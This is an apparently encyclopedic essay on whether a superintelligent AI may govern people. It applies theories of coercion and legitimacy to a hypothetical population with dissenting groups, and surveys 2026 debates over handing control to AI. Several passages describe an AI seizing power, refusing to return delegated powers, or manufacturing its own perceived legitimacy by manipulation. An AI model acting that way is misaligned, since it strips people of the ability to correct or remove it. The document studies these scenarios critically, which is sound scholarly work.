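# Coercion and negotiated cooperation in government by a superintelligent system

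## What would it mean for a superintelligent system to govern people?

Under government by a superintelligent system, an AI far more capable than any person would make the final decisions about how a society runs, including its laws, courts, and use of land and money. No such system governs anyone today. Philosophers and AI researchers study the idea because such an AI might take power or be given it, and because some of the people under it would object. Political philosophers have long asked when anyone may rule people who never agreed to it. A newer question is what changes when the ruler is more intelligent than all of its subjects.

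A handover is the deliberate transfer of final decisions about society from people to AI. The idea became publicly disputed in late 2026. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both rejected it, as Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), while Mowshowitz argued in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that the AI companies had no better plan.

### Superintelligence and the last word

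The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave the standard definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest people at almost everything, including creative work in science, wisdom and social skills. The definition does not require good aims or consciousness. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects, and which do many things worse than a single person does, such as holding a conversation. People have lived for centuries under organisations that know more than any one of them, but people of ordinary ability staffed those organisations. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) includes military capacity among the things at which a superintelligent AI would substantially surpass humans, which affects whether its subjects could ever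 remove it.

The term "singleton" describes a position of power rather than a level of ability. A singleton is a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order that no rival can overturn. According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), it can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could each be a singleton. A singleton might enforce only a few background conditions and otherwise go almost unnoticed. In a 1998 mailing-list post, Bostrom suggested that its goal could even be to let people pursue their own ends without coercion.

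How far a system rules people depends on whether they can overrule it. In setting a tax, for example, an advising system recommends a rate, and a parliament votes on it. An administering system calculates each household's bill under a law that parliament wrote, and officials can correct its mistakes. A system with final authority sets the rate, and no vote or court can change it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, borrows a related distinction between binding and non-binding authority, and puts rule by a superintelligence in the most troubling category, binding authority without a democratic process.

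In practice these roles overlap. Tony Bader, in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), describes a recruiter who approves a shortlist that an AI has already ranked. The recruiter still has the authority to choose, but has less control over how the choice took shape. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, makes the same point about whole societies. Each transfer of a task to an AI can be sensible, but together the transfers separate formal human authority from effective control. A parliament could therefore still vote on decisions without effectively controlling them. One rough check is whether people have recently overruled the system on something important, and whether their decision held. This check can mislead, because a parliament that can still overrule the system may never do so if the system's advice is good.

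### A population of ten million

Suppose a superintelligent system governs 10 million people, roughly the population of Portugal, and its decisions are final. Eight million accept its rule. The other two million belong to three dissenting groups, each made up of people who together refuse its rule, entirely or on some matters.

| Dissenting group | People | Share of population | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
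| A religious farming community | 200,000 | 2% | No AI in its schools or medicine |
| A region | 1,500,000 | 15% | Its own laws and courts |
| A political movement | 300,000 | 3% | To build a rival system |

The farmers want an exemption from two services, which a singleton could grant without losing anything it needs. The region wants its own jurisdiction, which would reduce the singleton's control of territory but need not threaten its supremacy. The movement is a fifth of the region's size but wants a rival system, which is a far greater demand because it would end the singleton if it worked.

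The numbers are simplified to make each group unanimous, but a farming community includes children who did not choose their parents' religion or medicine, and some people in the region presumably like the system's courts. The numbers also leave out how the 8 million came to accept the system and whether anyone lives beyond its reach. If an outside power could overturn the system, it is a very strong government rather than a singleton, and people who reject it may have somewhere to go.

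### Coercion and the baseline

Coercion means getting people to comply by force, or by threatening to make them worse off than they would otherwise be. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes force, which acts on the body, from threats, which work through the will. Guards use force when they lock someone in a cell. Someone who gives in to a threat still acts, but does so to avoid a harm.

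Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on the subject, which shaped nearly all the later discussion, dealt only with threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* has a simplified version of his account with six conditions. In terms of the test case, the system coerces the farmers into giving up their AI-free schools if and only if:

1. the system aims to keep them from running such schools;
2. it communicates a claim to them;
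3. the claim is that, if they run the schools, it will bring about some consequence that makes running them less attractive than giving them up;
4. the farmers find the claim credible;
5. they give up the schools;
6. they do so partly to make that consequence less likely.

A superintelligent ruler would usually meet the fourth condition easily, but the fifth, which requires coercion to succeed, is awkward. If the farmers keep their schools open and suffer for it, then on Nozick's account nobody has coerced them, even though they have more to complain about than neighbours who gave in. Other philosophers, including Grant Lamond, drop this requirement and treat coercion as a technique that may or may not work. Nozick's account also leaves out direct force, which any account of government needs to include, because a state that imprisons a defiant person has enforced its decision without changing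 the prisoner's mind.

Most of the argument since Nozick has been about the words "worse off". The comparison needs a baseline, which describes how things would go for the person without the proposal. A proposal is a threat if the consequence the person likes less, of the two possible ones, is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it is not. A robber who will hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her purse is making a threat, because normally she would keep her purse and stay unhurt. A travel agent who will give her no holiday unless she pays is making an offer, because normally nobody gives her a free holiday. A proposal that rewards compliance and also punishes refusal counts as a threat on this test, so the system could not turn a fine on the farmers' schools into an offer by adding a subsidy for those who close them.

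Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat can depend on whether the baseline is what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning for no reason proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs a certain task. Compared with what usually happens, this is an offer, since the slave would otherwise be beaten. But nobody should be beating him at all, so the proposal is a threat if the baseline is what morality requires. Where the two baselines conflict, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers, and concluded that the owner threatens the slave.

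This matters more for a superintelligent ruler than for a robber, because a ruler that controls the conditions of daily life also controls what people come to expect. The system could cut the region's medical supplies without explanation, wait a few years, and then propose to restore them if the region closes its courts. Judged only against the expected course, that proposal is an offer, so the expected course cannot be the only baseline for such a ruler. The moral baseline also has a weakness, because applying it requires knowing what the system owes the region, and the two sides disagree about that.

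Withdrawing a service that people have come to rely on may also be a threat, even if nobody owed it to them. Suppose the system has run the region's hospitals well for ten years, though it had no duty to open them, and now says it will close them unless the courts close. Another of Nozick's cases, which *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* also discusses, suggests that this is a threat. A drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 will now sell it only if the addict also performs some disagreeable task. Morally, the dealer ought to supply no drug at all, but Nozick still counts the proposal as a threat because the expected course of events, which the addict prefers, includes the usual dose.

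David Zimmerman went further and argued that some offers coerce as well. If an employer offers a destitute islander a pittance, and has also stopped the islander from building a boat to leave, then the right baseline is the life the islander could have had without that interference. A system that forbade the region to train its own doctors, and then offered medical care in exchange for obedience, would be doing the same thing as the employer. Joan McGregor's account doesn't use a baseline. She holds that a stronger party coerces a weaker one when the weaker one depends on it, when it has influence over whether some serious evil befalls the weaker one, and when it takes advantage of both facts. Almost any bargain between a superintelligence and a dissenting group would risk counting as coercive by that test. She may be right, but if nearly every bargain counts as coercive, the test is of little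 help in telling a decent settlement from a bad one.

Some philosophers reserve the word "coercion" for pressure that is morally wrong, so that a police officer who orders a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot does not coerce him. They do so because, in their view, only wrongful pressure cancels a person's consent or excuses what the person does. But in arguments about government, this usage lets a ruler deny that it coerces anyone simply by insisting on its right to rule. If "coercion" also covers justified threats, we can ask whether a superintelligent system coerces people separately from whether it has the right to do so.

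### Every state coerces

All states, including democracies, coerce people in the plain sense of the word. A citizen who voted against a tax still has to pay it, and one who keeps refusing will eventually face the police. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea through several centuries. Aquinas held that coercive power belongs to the very notion of law, and Locke defined political power as a right to make laws with penalties up to death. The twentieth-century legal theorist Hans Kelsen held that law differs from other social orders because officials carry it out even against a person's will, using physical force if the person resists. Kant argued, as people still do, that force is justified when it stops one person from invading another's freedom, because it then hinders a hindrance to freedom. So using force against some of the 2 million would not by itself distinguish the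 system from the government of Denmark.

The dispute is about who authorised the force, whom the ruler uses it against, and whether anyone can take the power back. Locke cared about all three. He thought that the arbitrary power of one man who commands a hundred thousand is more dangerous to a person than that of a hundred thousand men acting singly, and he concluded that nobody could sensibly hand such power to a ruler. He also thought that officials have no authority beyond its set limits. In his example, if an officer with a warrant to arrest a man in the street breaks into the man's house to serve it, the man may resist him as he would a robber.

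The hardest part of being governed by a superintelligence is taking the power back. Legislatures already delegate large decisions to central banks and regulators, and Rost points out that this works because the legislature can monitor the agency, judge its performance and revoke its mandate. If the agency is vastly more capable, the roles may reverse, since the agency would understand the legislature far better than the legislature understands it. The philosopher Philip Pettit would object even to a kind system, because he defines domination as being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. A singleton, meaning a single power that governs the whole world, would also remove the outside remedies for bad government. Bostrom notes that people can now leave a badly run state, that other states may overtake or invade it, and that better-run neighbours can inspire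 reform. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton, and he thinks that a singleton might last for ever once in place.

### Power, authority and legitimacy

Bare power is the ability to get one's way, as a gunman can with a shopkeeper. Authority also involves a standing to give orders that people treat as binding because of who gave them, as they do with a judge's orders. Legitimacy is the moral right to rule. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among the governed that a ruler has that right, and they can be wrong whether they believe it or deny it.

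Many lawyers and social scientists treat legitimacy as a matter of what people believe. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) defines it as a widespread belief that power is being exercised rightfully, and cites the legal scholar Richard Fallon, for whom the belief counts "whether warranted or not". The paper also draws on the political theorist David Beetham, who argued that rulers need much more coercion when their subjects lack this belief. He argued that this coercion takes a lot of resources to maintain, and that such regimes can collapse very quickly because force is their only defence. Beetham was writing about human rulers, however, and a machine that could easily watch everyone might not need many resources to maintain constant coercion.

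The system has perceived legitimacy among most of its subjects, since the 8 million accept its rule. Their acceptance is weaker evidence of actual legitimacy than it would be for a human government, because a superintelligence by definition has better social skills than any politician and could itself create much of the belief that it is legitimate. Philosophers disagree about whether governing well could give it the right to govern. David Estlund, for example, calls the step from "expert" to "boss" a fallacy. They also disagree about what would count as consent to its rule.

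### Three ways of imposing rule

The system might seize control or refuse to return powers that people had lent it. No person would then have authorised its use of force, and the dissenting groups could complain only to the system itself.

A company or a state might instead impose rule through a system it commands. Bostrom considers the possibility that a single state, an elite group or even one person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else. The people in command would then make the final decisions, and the system would administer rather than govern. In Abiri's view, a milder version already exists, because when Anthropic writes the principles that govern its AI's behaviour, it in effect asks the public to trust it with political choices the public had no part in making.

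Or the majority of 8 million could vote to give the system final authority over all 10 million, by the same procedure most people accept for ordinary laws. But the losers of an ordinary vote can try to win the next one. If nobody can remove the system afterwards, the other 2 million lose that chance, and the 8 million can't reverse their decision if they change their minds.

The farmers might live under the same rules in all three cases, but their options for changing those rules would differ. Against a company or a state, they can try to replace the people in command or bring them under law. Against a majority, they can try to persuade voters, but only before the handover. Against a system that rules on its own account, they can get only the concessions it chooses to make. It will not always be clear which case they are in, because a government that starts out commanding the system may end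 up doing little more than signing the system's decisions after enough delegations of the kind Fortunato describes.

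## Who would rule under the plans now on offer, and who would be asked?

Researchers, essayists and company heads have proposed several arrangements for a world with superintelligent AI. The proposals differ on who has final authority, whose agreement the planners seek, what people who refuse may do, and whether anyone can undo the arrangement later. Some would give final authority to an AI, while others would keep it with people by slowing the technology down or not building it. Most of the proposals deal with whole countries or companies, so applying them to the farmers, the region and the movement takes some interpretation.

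### The AI nanny

Bostrom's singleton is a possible outcome rather than a plan, and the idea leaves open who would set it up and whether anyone else would have a say. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something more definite in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). His nanny would be an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, while people worked out what they wanted. Its designers would fix its goals in advance, and within 200 years it would have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

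Goertzel gave the nanny a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. This would do little for the 2 million dissenters, because they are only a fifth of the population. It would protect the farmers' schools only if most of the other 8 million people sided with the farmers. The nanny would also have to prevent any technology that threatened its work, which rules out the movement's rival system. Goertzel meant the nanny to be temporary, but its power would pass to another AI, not back to people.

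### Five forms of handover

The essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea of a handover to AI in *Against Against Handover*, published in October 2026. He distinguishes two views there, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* Successionism is the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even if human interests suffer badly, and almost everyone in AI safety rejects it. Handoverism is the view that people should keep putting their own interests first, but that aligned AIs (those whose goals fit what people want from them) may serve those interests best in positions of control. Alexander, who compares the state to a service provider, finds handoverism plausible.

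Parekh's list starts from human rule as it is today and gives five forms of handover: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". They leave the dissenting groups in quite different positions.

A Kemalist AI would rule only for a time. The name refers to Kemal Atatürk, whose party governed Turkey alone for about two decades before it allowed real competition, then gave up power after losing the 1950 election. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because Atatürk died in 1938 and his successor let rivals stand. A machine need not die or have a successor, so a temporary AI ruler would have to end its own rule while it still had the power to continue. People in the region could reasonably ask what would make it do so.

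"President Claude" (Claude is Anthropic's AI model) and "Parliament of Angels" are named after institutions that the public can normally vote out. If voters could dismiss President Claude at the next election, it would not have final authority in the sense used here, and the region could campaign against it as it would against a human president. If nobody could dismiss it, the title would make no difference to the region. A parliament of AIs might restrain its members, but that helps dissenters only if some members take their side, and AIs trained in similar ways may well make the same mistakes.

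In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from force, theft and fraud, and enforces their contracts. An AI that kept to this role would enforce only a common minimum, a short list of rules for everyone. The farmers would keep their schools, and the region could probably keep most of its own laws. The movement would be worse placed, because a watchman that a rival could overthrow would offer little guarantee to anyone else. The watchman would also decide the limits of its own job. Pettit calls that kind of power domination, even if the watchman never abuses it.

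In the last form, which Parekh says Alexander likes best, people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit. The dissenters might do very well, since a wise ruler could decide to leave the farmers alone and let the region govern itself. But they would have no rule to appeal to if the AI decided otherwise.

Supporters say humanity would do all of this by choice, but the difficulty is whose choice it would be. A vote by the 8 million would leave out everyone else, and a company with a powerful enough system might not hold a vote at all. This worry lies behind a dispute over what Alexander calls "plan C". *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes it as a plan for the AI companies that care most about safety to build very powerful AI as early as they can, spend their lead on making it safer, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Buterin,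 a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks this is in practice the same as openly nationalistic plans to win the AI race. In both, a small group decides that it is the good side and should build powerful AI first.

That fairly describes who gets asked under plan C, since nobody outside the company does, but it is a less fair summary of what Alexander wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, strongly disagrees with Alexander but says that Alexander still supports advocacy for a global pause. Alexander opposes a strategy that relies mainly on safety-minded people leaving the AI companies and raising the alarm.

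### What the AI companies want, and what others say they want

The dispute became much more heated on November 25, 2026, when the news site Axios reported on views inside Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. They said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. "Some employees" could mean a handful or a majority. The claim also combines a prediction with a recommendation, and a person can accept the prediction without supporting the recommendation.

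Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro reports that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not give up self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. According to a fuller summary of his post by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), he also said that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguished governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He did want limits on AI that builds its own successors (recursive self-improvement). Axios stood by its report.

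Amodei's earlier remarks give some support to both sides. Mills quotes a February 2026 interview in which he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but she also notes that he expects many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Most of her examples concern tasks or workplaces, such as AI systems that lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. They do not show that he wants an AI government.

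Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggests that in one possible future economy, AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. A system that decides who gets what is governing, at least if nobody can overrule it. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, compares the arrangement to parents who provide for their children's material needs and decide how to reward or punish them. The essay acknowledges that Amodei wrote with deep uncertainty, and Mills adds that Amodei thought the AIs' judgements could derive from human values. The passage is weak evidence of a plan in 2026 because it only raised a possibility, two years earlier.

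Commentators disagree about whether to believe the denial. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. These may include Tom Brown, a co-founder, who according to Parekh said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to a counterexample was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which he doubted had received full corporate approval. He also reports that Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, disavows a handover.

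Amodei publicly opposes government by AI, and the claim that he privately favours it is other people's inference. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, makes an objection that does not depend on Amodei's private views. Lovely argues that nobody voted for building machines that can replace people, and that people would not vote for it if they could. If that is right, a company may promise democratic control over what its AI does after already making the most important decision without asking anyone. Amodei could answer that legislatures are free to regulate his company, but that answer is good only if they can act in time.

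Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the attitude extends well beyond Anthropic. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying in a Harvard lecture that the industry shares an intuition that the change is inevitable, not a belief that it is good. In *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay based on the lecture, he considers how people could keep control of their institutions. He presents the essay as his own view, not necessarily his employer's.

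In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an employee at a large AI company. He told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even the hopeful versions of this future leave little room for self-determination. She estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote this, and "some version" includes people who dread the outcome as well as people who look forward to it. Her estimate is therefore an informed guess about a mood, and does not show how many people would vote for a handover.

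Other company heads have publicly taken the opposite side. Castro reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept one. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of adopting slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much as his. He has a point, because whether people keep making the final decisions depends on what the systems do and who can stop them. The companies differ less in those respects than in their public statements.

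Anthropic's constitution for its AI, Claude, describes how the model should think and behave. The January 2026 version tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. To judge legitimacy, Claude should ask whether people gained the power by a process widely recognised as fair, whether the power remains subject to real checks, and whether its holders act openly. By those tests, a majority vote for permanent AI rule would do well on process and openness but badly on checks, because nobody could contest the result afterwards. The constitution urges extreme caution about giving AIs power that could become irrevocable, and says that Anthropic wants to avoid such decisions for now. The words "for now" allow for a later handover, which is roughly what the critics suspect.

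### Ways to keep the last word with people

Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that handing control to AI is unpopular and a poor solution, but have nothing better. He argues that the alternatives he has seen either involve something worse or would soon fail, and that the only better plan he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. His claim depends on whether people can control systems far more capable than themselves. If they cannot, a plan that promises both superintelligence and human control will end with AI in control, though nobody chose that.

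The computer scientist Boaz Barak believes people can stay in charge. According to Mowshowitz, Barak would use monitoring and control to keep them there, and would rely on well-behaved AIs to stay ahead of misaligned ones so that the misaligned ones never become strong enough to endanger the world. Barak accepts that the current path does not lead to this outcome. His approach needs a cap on the speed of AI progress, and he does not know a good way to set one.

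On November 30, 2026, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that the AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two men also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The agreement would be among companies, though, and a company that stayed out could ignore the limits unless a government made it comply.

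AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, puts governments in charge of the slowdown. Its six authors, among them Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, present it mainly as a recommendation and not as a forecast of what governments will do. In the scenario:

- the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence;
- all AI research becomes public, so that other countries can see what is happening and enforce safety rules;
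- dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders;
- the great powers deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction";
- superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

The phrase in the fourth item adapts the idea of nuclear deterrence. Each side can destroy the other's AI computing hardware, so neither gains by breaking the deal and racing ahead. This helps enforce the deal without a world government, but a state that abandoned the deal would risk losing its data centres. That threat is coercion in the sense used here, whether or not it is justified.

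According to the paper, if the race continues, people will probably not keep effective control of their AIs as these become superintelligent, and the result could easily be that everyone dies. The race could also end badly even if the winner's AI does as it is told, because a tiny group of people or even one person might control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The AIs would offer this group various ways to proceed, some of which would amount to taking over the world. Publishing the research and spreading the technology among many companies should prevent such a lead. But it would also bring many more organisations close to being able to build a superintelligence, so the plan needs its inspections to work for more than a decade. A separate supplement covers covert AI projects.

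The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley wants governments to go further and halt the development of superintelligence. Bensinger and colleagues argue that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction, because the AI would very probably pursue the wrong goals. They believe a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent this. The institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could still use existing AI.

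A halt of this kind would also need force behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. People who think the danger is much smaller would be living under a rule they had rejected, enforced by other countries' air forces. If he is right about the danger, they could hardly complain, since one defector could kill everyone. Much of the disagreement over a halt is therefore about how likely extinction is.

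### Whose agreement would count

| Plan | Who has the last word | Whose agreement the planners seek | What dissenters may do | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI nanny (Goertzel) | The AI, within fixed goals | Nobody's, though it avoids what a strong majority would oppose | Suggest that it has misread its goals | No, power passes to a more intelligent AI |
| Temporary AI ruler (Alexander) | The AI, for a time | That of whoever makes the handover | Wait for its rule to end | Yes, if the AI steps down |
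| AI as "God" (Alexander) | The AI | That of whoever makes the handover | Whatever the AI allows | Only if the AI agrees |
| Plan C (Alexander) | The leading company, and perhaps later its AI | Nobody's outside the company | Protest, or lobby governments | Doubtful after release |
| Amodei's stated position | Elected governments | Voters' | Oppose it by democratic means | Yes, while people can still overrule the AI |
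| Limits on capability (Altman and Brockman) | People | The AI companies' | Stay out, if they are companies | Yes |
| Plan A, up to 2040 (AI 2040) | Governments | That of the United States and China first | Build AI openly, within the rules | Yes, but a state that defects risks its hardware |
| Halt (MIRI) | Governments | That of the states that sign | Anything except build more powerful AI | Yes, governments can lift it |

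None of these plans requires the agreement of a minority within a country. The planners seek agreement, if at all, from companies, states or voters as a whole. The region has 1.5 million people, more than Estonia, but it would not take part in a negotiation between states, and its national government would sign on its behalf. The farmers are in the same position and have fewer votes. Treaties and laws normally work this way, which is usually tolerable because a later government can change them. Having no say is far more serious under the plans that nobody can reverse.

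The movement would fare badly under nearly all of these plans. The nanny and the halt would both forbid its rival system, and an AI with godlike powers could presumably prevent one easily. Plan A is a partial exception. The movement could start a company and compete openly, but it would have to publish its research and accept the same limits as everyone else. People who oppose a handover therefore still have to explain when they may use force on someone who wants to build an AI.

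Under a halt, the dissenters would instead be the 8 million who would have welcomed the system's rule. The farmers would get what they want without asking, since no superintelligent system would be running schools or hospitals. The 8 million would lose, and the loss could be large. According to Mills, Amodei and others think that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Lifting the halt later would not give back the years lost by people who died of a disease the system would have cured. The survivors among the 8 million could still campaign to lift the halt, whereas the 2 million might have no way to end a permanent handover.

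## Does governing well give a system the right to govern?

A superintelligent system might govern far better than any human government has. Suppose it halves deaths from disease among the 10 million, settles lawsuits in days and wastes almost no public money. Anyone who then insists on human rule is asking other people to die sooner, or to wait years for justice, for the sake of a principle. Instrumentalist philosophers hold that political institutions are legitimate to the extent that they produce just outcomes. On their view, elections are a means to good government, and people should replace them if something better comes along. Rost, who finds serious faults in the idea of rule by a superintelligence, still calls this argument the strongest case for it.

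### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave this kind of argument its most influential form, the service conception of authority. The problem, as Raz put it in *The Problem of Authority*, is how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer was that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already had good reason to do. Consent plays only a minor part. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

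1. **Normal justification.** People act better on the reasons that already apply to them if they follow the authority's orders than if they don't.
2. **Independence.** On the matter in question, getting the right result is more important than deciding for oneself.
3. **Dependence.** The authority bases its orders on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to its subjects.

Raz also thought that a legitimate order replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than adding one more reason to weigh. Suppose an official drug list is right about 98 of 100 medicines, and a farmer goes against it in the ten cases where she feels surest it is wrong. Even if those ten include both of the list's mistakes, she corrects two errors and makes eight new ones, so she is right about only 92 medicines. Unless she has a reliable way to spot the mistakes, she does best by always following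 the list.

In Raz's view, a person who obeys an authority keeps her self-reliance because she uses her own judgement to decide whom to obey, much as she does when she relies on a technical device. Kirby points out that people can also do the right thing because they fear punishment or because someone manipulates them. On Kirby's reading, Raz therefore requires that people be able to use the authority to guide their own conduct, not just that they behave well. A superintelligent system could probably steer people towards healthier lives without their noticing, which might be good for them but would not be legitimate authority in this sense.

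### Drug safety and the farmers' schools

The system has a good claim to govern drug safety. Nobody in the farming community can run a trial on 20,000 patients, and people who followed the system's rules would almost certainly take fewer dangerous drugs than people who relied on their own judgement. The independence condition is also easy to meet, since few people think they need to estimate the risk of liver damage themselves for their lives to be their own. The farmers reject AI in medicine, but the system could keep a contaminated drug out of their shops without using AI to treat them.

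The community's schools are different because they pass on a way of life as well as skills like fractions, which the system might teach better than any farmer. Raz valued autonomy, meaning that people partly create their own lives through the projects, commitments and relationships they choose. Parents who bring up a child in their faith are doing this, and it can be better for them to make such decisions themselves, even if they do the job a little worse. But the child has an interest in autonomy too, so the independence condition gives the farmers a good case for choosing teachers and methods, and a much weaker one for running a school that leaves its pupils unable to live anywhere else.

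The farmers may not like Raz's grounds for protecting them. They would say that they owe it to God to keep machines out of the classroom. Raz, a realist about reasons, thought that a person's reasons are generally facts that do not depend on what the person believes. If God does not exist, or does not object to machines in the classroom, the farmers have no such duty, and only the value of choosing one's own life remains in their favour. A ruler confident about theology could give that value little weight.

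For the region, the answer would depend on the subject. The system might have authority over how courts assess DNA evidence but not over marriage law. The movement would probably have the weakest case against the system's authority, because a badly built rival could harm everyone and the system would know the most about whether the rival was safe. But the system would be judging its own competitor, which is a reason to distrust its verdict despite its knowledge.

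So even if Raz is right, a ruler can have authority on one subject but not another, or over one person but not her neighbour, since a pharmacologist needs the drug list less than a farmer does. Governments claim authority over everyone on whatever they legislate about, and Raz's service conception rarely supports so broad a claim for any ruler.

Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby thinks this requirement creates a dilemma. If people must reliably believe that the authority meets the other conditions, they keep their self-reliance, but Raz loses his case for a government that promotes good lives among citizens who have false beliefs about what is good. If they don't need that belief, Raz can keep his case but can't preserve their self-reliance. Placani (2021) doubts that people can satisfy the knowledge requirement at all.

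A superintelligent ruler's record would be even harder to judge. Rost notes that judging it means comparing results with what would have happened otherwise, and that the system would change so much that no credible comparison might remain. The system could also anticipate and shape the statistics people used to judge it. Drug safety can again be checked fairly well, because an independent hospital can give a drug to half its patients at random and count the deaths. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar accepts that such trials can make an opaque medical tool tolerable, but adds that when computer systems exercise power over people, there is often no such verification, and often no trust or shared interest either.

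### The state as a service provider

Scott Alexander's comparison of the state to a service provider offers a more direct argument for AI rule. Most people want electricity without wanting to run an electricity company, and they can change supplier without feeling that they have lost their freedom. If a state is a supplier of roads, courts and safety, then replacing it with an AI that supplies them better is just another change of supplier. This is persuasive for much of what governments do, such as renewing driving licences, where few people would miss the human official.

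Alexander goes much further than driving licences, since his preferred handover would leave everything to a godlike AI. Zhou (2026) objects to this in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*. Mowshowitz reports a related complaint from Teslo, who told a reporter that AI is the first Silicon Valley technology whose stated goal is to reduce human agency. The electricity company was harmless because its customers were free to compare suppliers, which someone who has handed over everything can no longer do. Its customers can also sue it in a court it does not own. The 2 million could do neither against a singleton.

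Some institutions also do more than provide services. Cyr (2015), in *Functional and Existential Authorities*, distinguishes institutions that perform a function from those that embody a community. A water board is the first kind. The region presumably wants its own courts partly because they would be its own, and better courts run by an outsider would not satisfy that wish. Defenders of the service view could reply that self-government is itself a service people value, but if so, the system cannot provide it by governing for them.

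Lazar argues more generally in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that people should ask whether the right people hold power, as well as whether it serves good purposes and follows a proper procedure. The more an institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that the authority to run it comes from them. Lazar's example is the dispute during the COVID-19 pandemic over using smartphones to trace contacts, which could have created a central database of whom people had met. Apple and Google, which controlled the phones' software, supported only a design that avoided such a database. Someone who thinks they chose well can still object that two companies made the choice.

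Social media shows how people may react when a service provider makes the rules. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that the platforms gave many more people access to an audience, but the public still came to question why a handful of firms should decide what others could see and say. Meta responded with an Oversight Board, a court-like body that publishes reasoned decisions. Abiri thinks such procedures can make the rules less arbitrary but cannot justify the company having so much power. This evidence concerns only perceived legitimacy, and it is hard to interpret because users also had many complaints about the service itself.

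### Experts, bosses and guardians

Estlund objects that being an expert does not make someone the boss. A dentist knows better than her patients what sugar does to their teeth, but she may not take away their sweets. The political philosopher Daniel Viehoff reaches the same conclusion with an argument that does not depend on doubting expertise, so it would still apply to a much better expert.

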